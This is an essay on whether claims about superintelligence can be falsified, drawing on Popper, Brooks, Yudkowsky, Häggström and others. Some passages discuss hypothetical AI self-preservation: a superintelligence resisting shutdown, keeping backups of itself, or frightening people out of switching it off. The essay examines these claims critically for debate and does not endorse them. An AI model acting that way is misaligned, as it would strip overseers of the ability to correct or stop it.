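# Whether claims about superintelligence far beyond current technology can be tested

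## Superintelligence, Life 3.0 and the meaning of falsifiability

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but many authors have described what one would do, how quickly it might appear and whether people could control it. Max Tegmark's well-known book *Life 3.0* (2017) follows the possible future of intelligent machines over billions of years. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that nobody can show a claim about technology so far beyond our own to be false. Devdatt Dubhashi applied that objection to Tegmark's book in *AI futures* (2021), a review for the magazine Communications of the ACM. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "falsifiable" means and on the claim in question.

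### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because chess is all it can do. Other authors set the threshold elsewhere, so whether a prediction about AGI came true can depend on the definition used. Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the human level. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, so in his usage a superintelligence need not be conscious or have a mind like ours.

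In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, proposed the idea in 1965, as Impett recounts in *Prometheus Wired*. Good expected the first ultra-intelligent machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

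In a fast takeoff, AI goes from below human level to far above it in days or weeks rather than years or decades. Recursive self-improvement could happen without a fast takeoff, since each round of research might take a year. Tegmark calls the process an "intelligence explosion" when the rounds are quick and end in superintelligence.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, takes his title from a division of life into three stages according to how much of itself a living thing can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0. Evolution gives them both their bodies (the hardware) and their behaviour (the software), and *Life 3.0* describes them as unable to redesign either within a lifetime. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can rewrite much of their software by learning a language or a trade but are largely stuck with their bodies. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign both. The boundaries are loose, and Tegmark suggests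 that mice might count as 1.1, since they learn a good deal but lose most of it when they die, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees as 2.1. In his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that the book has little about hardware and that its core is a scenario in which AI systems quickly redesign their own software.

### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) introduced "falsifiable" as a technical term for a claim that some possible observation would contradict. "The shop on the corner never opens on Sundays" is falsifiable because seeing the shop open on a Sunday would contradict it. The claim is falsifiable even if it is true and nobody ever makes that observation. "The shop opens whenever the owner feels like it" is not falsifiable if the only evidence of how the owner feels is whether the shop is open.

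Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, traced the idea of falsifiability to Vienna in 1919. His friends admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology, and they found confirmations of them everywhere. Popper once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit his theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

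He then imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since each theory could explain either act equally well, neither act was evidence for either theory.

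Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear to have moved slightly away from it. Astronomers could check this by photographing the same stars during an eclipse and at night, then measuring the difference. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the shift. The prediction impressed Popper because it was risky. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have failed. He concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. Testability therefore comes in degrees. For example, the claim that the shop never opens on Sundays or Mondays is riskier than the claim that it never opens on Sundays.

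### Existence claims

Popper's introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), dated 1982, defines falsifiability strictly. A statement is falsifiable if and only if it has at least one potential falsifier, meaning a description of a particular, observable event that logically conflicts with it. His example for "all swans are white" is the statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. Popper notes that this did not happen, but the event only has to be possible.

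"Somewhere there is a black swan" behaves the other way round. One find proves it, but no search refutes it, because the swan may always be somewhere the searchers have not looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns. Write S(x) for "x is a swan" and W(x) for "x is white":

- All swans are white: ∀x (S(x) → W(x))
- Somewhere there is a swan that is not white: ∃x (S(x) ∧ ¬W(x))

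Each line is the negation of the other. A report of a single black swan refutes the universal claim and proves the existence claim, but no report of a single swan can prove the universal claim or refute the existence claim. Popper gave another example of an existence claim, that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. If someone tries the ceremony and no devil appears, a believer can always reply that some essential detail was missing.

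"Superintelligence will exist some day" has the same form. A single working system would prove it, but no number of years without one would refute it. Adding a date makes refutation possible. If the claim is "superintelligence will exist by the end of 2040", people can check on 1 January 2041 whether it has failed. Specifying a place and time has the same effect for swans, since a walk through the Volksgarten is enough to refute "there is a black swan in this park now". To test the dated claim about superintelligence, people also have to agree on what would count as one and be reasonably sure that nobody is hiding one.

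The claim that no machine will ever be superintelligent is universal, so one superintelligent machine would refute it, but no number of failed attempts to build one would prove it. By Popper's criterion, this claim is falsifiable, while the claim that some machine will eventually be superintelligent is not. This difference comes from the form of the two claims and doesn't indicate which is true.

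Existence claims do appear in respectable science, where a surrounding theory makes them testable. The periodic table implied that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists then knew what to look for, and they found hafnium. Similarly, if someone claimed that a stated amount of computing power and a stated training method were enough for superintelligence, other people would know what to try.

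### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

In the strict sense, a claim is unfalsifiable when no possible observation would count against it. Popper's example is the view that all human actions are selfish, since its defender can always suppose a selfish motive behind a generous act. Undated existence claims are also unfalsifiable in this sense. More research will not make either kind of claim testable. Someone has to reword the claim, by adding a date or by stating beforehand what would count as an unselfish act.

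Often, though, people who call a claim unfalsifiable mean only that nobody can check it yet. Before spacecraft flew around the Moon, no one could check a claim about mountains on its far side, but anyone could describe an observation that would contradict it. Such a claim is untestable in practice but falsifiable by Popper's definition. Popper considered Einstein's theory falsifiable because a refutation was clearly possible, even though the instruments of the time could not settle the result with complete certainty.

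Many claims about superintelligence seem to be falsifiable in principle but not yet testable in practice. For example, the claim that any superintelligence will resist being switched off would be contradicted by one that lets its operators switch it off. But someone would first have to build a superintelligence to observe this, and the experiment could be dangerous if the claim is true.

Calling a claim unfalsifiable can also be a complaint about the people who hold it. Popper thought that some early Marxist predictions were testable and had been falsified, but that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. His simplest example, in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, is someone who sees a black swan and says it cannot be a swan because swans are essentially white. To prevent this, Popper required anyone who presents a theory as scientific to specify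 the conditions under which they would give it up. Both sides of the argument about AI can fail this requirement. A believer in superintelligence may postpone its arrival by a decade whenever the predicted date passes, and a skeptic may decide, each time a machine masters some task, that the task never needed intelligence.

The strength of the objection to *Life 3.0* depends on what "unfalsifiable" means. If no possible observation could count against a claim, waiting for evidence is pointless. If such an observation is possible but can't currently be made, the right response is uncertainty, which rules out confident denials as much as confident predictions. If the objection is that people defending the claim evade refutation, the critic needs to show someone doing this, and quoting the claim isn't enough.

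### Auxiliary assumptions and novel predictions

Even someone who plays fair rarely meets a clean refutation. To get an observable prediction out of a theory, scientists nearly always need further assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the starting conditions. These are auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a theory T and an assumption A together imply a prediction P:

(T ∧ A) → P

If P turns out false, it follows that T and A are not both true. Logic does not settle which of them to blame.

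The standard illustration is the orbit of Uranus. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that it did not match the orbit they had calculated from Newton's mechanics. Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's mechanics and rejected the assumption that all the planets had been found. They independently worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and Galle, at the Berlin observatory, looked there and found Neptune. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also describes an argument by Imre Lakatos, a philosopher whom Popper had taught. Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, nobody would have given up Newton's mechanics, and astronomers would have blamed the Earth's atmosphere or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. The philosopher Hilary Putnam likewise argued that working scientists suspect the auxiliary assumption first.

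Popper insisted he had said from the start that nobody can ever conclusively prove an empirical theory false. But physics is also "unfalsifiable" in this sense, so the point is no special objection to claims about superintelligence.

Some adjustments to a theory are good science and others are excuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper eventually condemned only those made solely to save the theory. The unseen planet was a legitimate adjustment because astronomers could look for it in a particular place and might not have found it. A forecaster might similarly expect a fast takeoff once AI systems begin to do AI research, then blame a shortage of chips when no takeoff follows. That explanation may be correct. It starts to resemble the Neptune case if the forecaster also predicts that laboratories with more chips should be advancing faster by some stated amount, and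 then checks. If the explanation gives the forecaster nothing further to check, it only saves the forecast.

Successful predictions vary in value too. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), Popper explains that the predictions most worth testing are those that do not follow from the current theory, and above all those that contradict it. A novel prediction is one made in advance that rival views would not have led anyone to expect. Eddington's eclipse is again the model, though Popper notes in a footnote that about half of the shift Einstein predicted also follows from classical physics if light is treated as a stream of projectiles. The prediction's novelty therefore lay largely in the size of the shift, which is a good reason to want numbers in a prediction.

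"AI systems will keep improving" is a poor candidate by this standard, since people with very different views of superintelligence can all expect it. Fast takeoff is a better one, because people with different views disagree about whether it will happen, and they could observe the outcome. In his essay for MIT Technology Review, Brooks himself expects such machines to develop gradually, giving people long experience with lesser ones before any superintelligence arrives. A takeoff within a week would contradict him, while a slow climb through human level and far beyond it, over decades, would contradict anyone who had predicted a fast takeoff.

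### Scientific status, truth and meaning

Popper said he wanted to separate the empirical sciences from everything else, not to determine when a theory is true. He knew that science often errs and that pseudoscience may stumble on the truth. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is false but still a scientific hypothesis by his criterion. Astrology fails the criterion, yet the astrologers' belief that heavenly bodies influence events on Earth was a forerunner of the correct theory that the Moon raises the tides. Galileo rejected that theory, and Popper suspected that its astrological origins were the reason.

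An unfalsifiable statement can still be meaningful. Popper proposed falsifiability partly in opposition to Wittgenstein, who in the *Tractatus* had dismissed as nonsense any statement that observation could not in principle settle. An untestable idea can be important and can later become testable, as Empedocles' ancient notion of evolution by trial and error did. Until then, its holders cannot claim the support of empirical evidence. So if every sentence about superintelligence in *Life 3.0* were unfalsifiable, that would not show that the sentences were false or that people could safely ignore them, but Tegmark could not cite observations in their favour.

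Popper may have been too quick to call psychoanalysis, his chief example, unfalsifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long rebuttal by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, based on Freud's own writings. In 1895 Freud wrote that phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute his theory of anxiety neurosis. His theory that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia implied that paranoia should become rarer where society relaxed its sanctions against same-sex relationships. Grünbaum concluded that psychoanalysis was testable and badly supported. He also pointed out that the story of the drowning child came from Popper, not from any of Freud's cases. If Grünbaum is right, Popper dismissed a large body of work as untestable without checking its claims one at a time, and a reviewer who calls a whole book about superintelligence unfalsifiable could easily make the same mistake.

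## Rodney Brooks's argument that claims about unknown technology cannot be refuted

Brooks (2017) published the argument on his blog on 7 September, and MIT Technology Review printed a shorter version on 6 October. It concerns "imagining magic", the second of seven mistakes he thought people make when they predict the future of AI. Brooks had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded two robotics companies. The wish to build AGI had brought him into the field, but he thought people were making claims about it that nobody could refute.

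### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks begins with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." He then imagines a time machine bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, which Newton knew, where someone hands him an iPhone. The phone glows in the dark, shows him a film of the English countryside, plays church music he recognises and displays the 500-odd pages of his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, which he learns to enlarge with two fingers.

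Newton had invented calculus, explained gravity and used a prism to show that white light is a mixture of colours. But he never separated chemistry from alchemy, and Brooks thinks that Newton, who was very interested in the occult, would have taken the phone for an occult object and could not have explained even roughly how it worked.

Suppose Newton then sees the phone take photographs, serve as a mirror, do arithmetic at great speed and count his steps. Brooks asks what else Newton might expect of it. Newton lived long before anyone understood electricity, so he would not know that the phone needs recharging and might think it works forever, as a prism does. Having seen it give light without fire, he might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold. In the blog version, Brooks also asks whether Newton would guess that he could use the phone to talk to people anywhere in the world,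 while in the magazine version someone shows him that he can.

Newton could therefore credit the phone with powers it lacks and miss one that it has. Brooks uses the example only against people who expect too much of future AI. He writes that when he debates whether anyone should fear AGI, people tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this is not an argument. Nobody knows how to build AGI, so its properties are unknown, and in debate it soon becomes "powerful without limit".

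### The argument in five steps

Brooks's reasoning runs as follows:

1. AGI, and superintelligence even more so, is far from any technology that people now have and understand.
2. When a technology is that far away, nobody knows its limits.
3. A technology whose limits nobody knows is indistinguishable from magic.
4. Nothing that anyone says about magic is falsifiable.
5. Arguments about such a technology therefore rest on faith and are not scientific.

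Brooks supported step 1 with examples of what technology could not yet do in 2017. He wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Biologists had known the complete wiring of the 302 neurons in a small worm, *C. elegans*, for about thirty years, yet a project to simulate the worm was not even halfway done. The remark about code is now out of date. Cal Newport is as dismissive of superintelligence as Brooks was, but in his September 2026 essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he describes AI agents as a tool that millions of software developers use every day. Someone who relies on step 1 therefore has to recheck it as the technology changes.

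The word "far" is also hard to apply to superintelligence. We know how far the technology of Newton's time was from the iPhone because we know about both. Nobody has seen superintelligence, so saying it is far away is itself a prediction about an unknown technology.

Step 2 is partly right. Newton would not know what the phone could do, but if he dropped it, he could calculate how long it would take to reach the chapel floor, because his laws apply to phones as well as to apples. General knowledge can set limits on a machine even if nobody understands how it works.

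Jeffrey Heninger (2023) gave an example in a piece for the research group AI Impacts, about a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. Nobody can measure the position more finely than the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and after 12 bounces that small error has grown to

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m

or roughly the size of the disks, so the predictor no longer knows which way the ball will go. This limit comes from the geometry of the bounces and applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. It is also a falsifiable claim about superintelligence, because a machine that reliably predicted the twentieth bounce would refute it.

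Some people who expect very powerful AI also accept that it will have limits. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said, "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, took this to mean that even superintelligent AI cannot bypass bottlenecks in the physical world.

The argument fails between steps 3 and 4, where "magic" changes meaning. The phone is magic to Newton in the sense that he cannot explain it. Every claim about it would be unfalsifiable only if it were magic in the sense that it might do anything at all, which does not follow from his ignorance. Newton could refute the guess that the phone runs forever by leaving it switched on for a few days, and the guess that it turns lead into gold by trying it on a piece of lead. Both guesses are falsifiable by Popper's criterion, and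 the example works only because readers already know they are false.

In Brooks's example, Newton lacks a theory of the phone but can at least examine it, whereas people who argue about superintelligence have neither a machine to examine nor a complete theory. Most of their claims are therefore untestable in practice, as claims about the far side of the Moon once were. This is a real obstacle, but it arises because the machine is absent, and it would also arise for an ordinary machine that nobody had yet built or understood.

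Step 5 is also too strong. A calculation or evidence about similar cases, for example, can be a good reason to believe something that people cannot yet test. Brooks was right to reject the statement "You do not understand how powerful it will be" because it gives no such reason.

### Unlimited power

Brooks's complaint is most convincing against claims of unlimited power. If someone holds that a superintelligence could overcome any obstacle, a critic cannot name an obstacle that would count as a counterexample. Adding a limit or a condition makes the claim easier to refute, just as adding a date does for an existence claim. For example, someone could check the claim "If AI systems take over all the research at a laboratory, its progress will at least double" without understanding how the systems think.

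Even careful writers sometimes argue in the way Brooks had in mind. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) respond to the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous superintelligence. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which include planning and persuasion. They argue that it would therefore foresee the attempt, and could keep backups of itself in many places or frighten people out of trying.

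This answer may be correct, but it rests on the definition and not on observations of any machine. The same answer could be given to almost any other safeguard a critic proposed, since defeating that safeguard would be one more thing the machine did better than people. The definition cannot settle whether greater intelligence is enough to overcome a particular safeguard, or whether anything that meets the definition can exist.

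One reader of Newport's essay made an equally quick argument from definition that superintelligence is impossible. The reader argued that a machine that never made mistakes and surpassed people at everything would run into the limits that Kurt Gödel discovered in formal proof. This argument defines superintelligence as infallible, but few people who use the word mean that.

### Brooks's own predictions

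If the properties of superintelligence are completely unknown, nobody can say what it will not do. Yet Brooks predicts that it will arrive gradually and surprise nobody. He expects "really grumpy" machines before any evil superintelligent ones, and merely annoying machines before those. In the blog version, he also denies that anyone could ever build a program that was clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goal but did not understand the trouble it was causing people. That claim covers all possible AI systems, yet he warns in the same essay that nobody knows the properties of AGI.

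Brooks is not quite consistent about whether AGI can exist. In the blog version, he says that "of course this is possible in principle" and later that we have no idea whether it can even exist. The magazine version keeps only the second remark. He may have meant that he believes in AGI but cannot prove it is possible, which would be a sensible position.

Brooks can defend his prediction of a gradual arrival without knowing how superintelligence would work, by pointing to how other technologies developed. The first GPS satellites went into orbit in 1978, but the US military did not generally accept the system's usefulness until the early 2000s. Factories still use a type of controller that dates from 1968. It is reasonable to expect AI to arrive slowly for similar reasons. But this defence relies on general evidence to support a prediction about an unknown technology, and people who disagree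 with Brooks can use such evidence too. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, point out that scientific breakthroughs sometimes bring large improvements quickly and that AI models have already shown abilities that were hard to predict.

If ignorance about superintelligence rules out all predictions about it, then it rules out Brooks's prediction of a gradual arrival as well as the predictions of people who fear superintelligence. But if general evidence can support a prediction, both sides have to compare their evidence.

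### Predicting the result without the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to believe that extrapolation breaks down once there are intelligences greater than our own.

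Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence. He accepts half of Brooks's argument. His reply, in the entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not predict them all. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that led to it. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become more confident that a program is strong, they become surer that it will win and less sure what it will play next.

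A second, imaginary program makes the point more exact. Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each possibility is. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one it will choose, you can give each of them 5 per cent. Now imagine a program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the probabilities you wrote down. In any position *s*, you expect a given move *m* equally from both programs:

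P(*m* | Deep Blue, *s*) = P(*m* | RandomBlue, *s*)

You expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move probably has a strength you missed, and you become less hopeful of winning. If RandomBlue plays the same move, you conclude that it is probably a blunder. You cannot calculate every continuation of the game, so you rely on knowing that Deep Blue selects its moves for their results.

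The prediction about Deep Blue is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people can know nothing about minds superior to their own. It does not show that they can predict what a superintelligence would achieve, because several features of chess make the prediction about Deep Blue testable. Everyone agrees on the rules and on what counts as winning. A chess program can play thousands of games, and losing one does almost no harm. The program also has a single known goal and cannot act outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine every move a chess program might make but knows that it will not knock over the board.

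People have used these features to settle real disputes. In 1968 David Levy, a chess master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. According to a history of computer chess from the University at Buffalo, he won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5, losing one game. His confident prediction was about a machine that nobody had yet built, but a lost match would have refuted it. No result in 1978 could have refuted the vaguer claim that computers would eventually beat the best players, which later turned out to be true.

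*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a more extreme match between AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying any human games, and all the world's grandmasters, who may discuss each move for a day. The writer would stake their life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before the humans won one. Nobody has played this match, but the confidence is understandable because AlphaZero's strength in other games is known.

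A chess player's earlier results let us call the player strong before the next game starts, but people who apply the chess analogy to superintelligence lack such independent evidence of strength. If we define a superintelligence as something that outdoes people at nearly everything, predicting that it would defeat them in a conflict adds little to the definition. To make a real prediction, someone would need to measure an AI system's ability in one set of tasks and then predict its success in another. They would also need to know the system's goals, which are a large part of what people disagree about.

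Yudkowsky has a partial answer to the problem of unknown goals. People who found a well-made alien machine could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, he thinks we can predict that intelligent systems with very different goals would gather energy and other resources. But the people in his example are examining a machine that already exists, as Newton is in Brooks's example.

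### "Nobody knows how to build one"

A simpler version of Brooks's objection became prominent in 2026. In his Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball writes that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, prompted this. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television.

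Newport replied on 10 September that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and do not know whether they are possible. He said that if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations away" from them, and making today's language models larger will not be enough. AI companies expect their models to find the missing innovations through recursive self-improvement, but Newport dismissed this idea as a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without any technical detail.

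Newport's two main claims, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that many innovations are still missing, do not fit together well. If nobody knows how to build one, it is hard to see how anyone can know that many innovations are missing. One of his readers objected that AI models went from almost complete failure to success on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, during 2026. A single test cannot show how many innovations remain, but such progress makes it harder to be sure that many do.

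The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a similar argument in a video for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. She said the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 is baseless. It depends on recursive self-improvement, she said, but nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build a machine smarter than us. She argued that if people knew, they would have built one already, and concluded that there is no rational basis for concern.

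Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute as Hattiangadi, disputes her argument in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). He says her conclusion could mean either that smarter-than-human AI is very unlikely by 2030 or that people should ignore the possibility however likely it is. He thinks the argument fails either way because the only fact it uses about AI is that the technology does not exist yet. Nobody knows in detail how to build any technology that does not exist, so by the same reasoning people should ignore all future technologies. Economists, for example, could no longer forecast growth, because most of the growth they expect comes from new technology.

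Hattiangadi's premise also has an exception in AlphaZero. Its developers could not have specified the operations needed to play chess at its level, but they could write a program that learned by itself. Engineers may therefore be able to build a system that surpasses them without first knowing how to do what it does. The method may not work for every kind of thinking, but not knowing what operations a system would carry out is a weak reason to believe that it will not.

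### Rutherford and Szilard

Häggström's main example is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Häggström argues that by Hattiangadi's standard Rutherford was entirely justified, since nobody could say how to release the energy. He adds that, by the same standard, Szilard and Albert Einstein were wrong to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in their letter of August 1939, because nobody had built one.

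Szilard thought that a nucleus struck by one neutron might release two. If each of those struck another nucleus, the number of reactions would double at every stage and reach 2ⁿ after *n* stages. Eighty stages would be enough for about 10²⁴ nuclei, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. In 1933 he did not know of any element that did this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and within months several groups, including Szilard's, had shown that the splitting releases extra neutrons.

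The letter to Roosevelt is therefore a poor counterexample to Hattiangadi. By August 1939 physicists could say which operation was needed and had measured the neutrons it released, so she could accept the warning and still reject warnings about superintelligence. Rutherford's remark is a better example because the lack of a known method did not justify his confidence, which proved misplaced within a day.

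Even so, the Szilard example only counts against confident denial. Someone who predicted nuclear power on 10 September 1933 would have been right, but would have had little evidence beyond the knowledge that nuclei contain a great deal of energy. Such examples are also easy to choose in hindsight. Alchemists, including Newton, did not know how to turn lead into gold either, and no later discovery made their methods work.

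Szilard's mechanism mattered because physicists could look for it by bombarding one element after another and counting the neutrons. Recursive self-improvement resembles the chain reaction, since each round of AI research is supposed to produce systems that can do the next round better. In both cases the outcome depends on whether each stage yields enough to sustain the next. People who expect an intelligence explosion are in roughly the position Szilard was in before 1939. They can describe a process that would have the result they predict, but they do not know whether each round would yield enough. That yield will probably be harder to measure than neutrons were, because research also depends on computing power, experiments and people.

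Häggström recommends technical studies that try to estimate whether AI research can be self-reinforcing, rather than resting his case on the analogy. He admits that these studies contain some speculation. A critic who thinks the estimates are wrong can dispute their data and assumptions without claiming that nobody can study the question.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises, then compared the reasoning of optimists and pessimists about AI risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Their disagreements about the danger of human extinction were mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of AI but not about how fast its abilities would grow or whether people could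 recover from a failure. Speakers also left about a third of their causal premises unstated. More facts about today's AI will not settle such a dispute until both sides say what they think those facts will lead to.

### From untestable to unfounded

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who invests in AI, rejected the whole idea that AI might destroy humanity because he saw no way to test it. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. In his view, the worriers' only answer was that nobody can prove it won't happen, and he called their position non-scientific. He objected particularly to drastic precautions based on it, which in some proposals included air strikes on data centres.

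These are fair questions. "You can't prove it won't happen" is a bad argument because people could use it to support precautions against almost anything. The question about the danger zone is also practical, since a government that wants to stop in time has to know what to watch for.

Andreessen did not apply the same standard to himself. He wrote that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, and that it does not have goals. He also expected it to help with everything from curing all diseases to interstellar travel. He gave no date for these benefits and did not say what would show that he was wrong about the danger. The same experiment would decide whether superintelligence would be disastrous or harmless, so if nobody can yet test one claim, nobody can test the other. Being untestable cannot make both claims less likely, because when one becomes less likely, the other becomes more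 likely.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) survey arguments against worrying about AI in *AI Risk Skepticism* and group many of them under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They reply that people can prepare for something even if it is hard to predict, and they compare the skeptics to people who buy a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. This comparison assumes that someone knows which safety measures to prepare. Michael Littman, a computer scientist they quote, thinks that nobody does. He compares designing safety measures for AGI to trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

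If Littman's objection is right, early safety work might be useless even if superintelligence is very dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that researchers have already published a good deal of useful work and can study today's AI systems.

Swoboda and colleagues examine three other popular reasons for dismissing the danger, namely that it distracts from the present harms of AI, that the real problem is human weakness, and that people will have many opportunities to intervene. They do not discuss the demand for a test, but they make a relevant point that if superintelligence is dangerous, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly. Häggström makes the same point about trial and error, which has worked well for inventors because others could learn from a crash and improve the design. Waiting for a decisive test is reasonable when people can repair the damage if it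 goes badly, but much less so when a failed test could be the disaster itself.

They also doubt that people would recognise the last safe moment. Developers understand little of how their models work and have been surprised by new abilities. Andreessen was right that nobody has clearly identified the danger zone, but that does not make it safe to continue without looking for it.

### Acting without a test

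People often have to act on untested claims, and they can do so sensibly by comparing probabilities and costs. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a certain precaution, *L* the size of the loss, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution would remove, and *C* its cost. On a simple calculation of expected losses, the precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the precaution, and the precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. The precaution is then worth taking if *p* is above 1 per cent. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would easily justify it, while someone who thought the probability was one in 10,000 would refuse. Both can decide before anyone builds a superintelligence.

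Reasoning with the same formula can go wrong if *L* is enormous, because even a tiny *p* then seems to justify any cost. Someone could demand almost anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Brooks's warning about unlimited power also applies to unlimited losses. The probability needs support that is independent of how bad the outcome would be. The other quantities are also open to dispute. Air strikes on data centres would be extremely costly, and nobody has shown how much they would reduce the risk.

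The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*. Economists distinguish between risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they do not. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) applies this distinction to a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. He argues that even someone with no evidence either way should think a catastrophe more likely than a first calculation suggests, because of how the layers relate to one another. For example, if each of four layers has an even chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. If they always fail together, it is 50 per cent. No experiment has shown which figure is closer to the truth.

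For that reason, an expert's estimate is weak evidence until the expert explains it. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Other people who make it are far less worried. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

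Waiting may not show which of two conflicting forecasts is better. Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, another gives 0.1 per cent, and an observer at first finds them equally credible. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the observer's confidence in the first person should fall only from 50 per cent to about 47, because the first person gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.999. A catastrophe would favour the first person's forecast by a factor of 100, but there might be no survivors to compare the two.

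But if someone gave a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe by a fixed date, survival past that date would count heavily against their forecast. Many confident warnings have no date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and years without a catastrophe cannot refute that claim until someone builds superintelligence.

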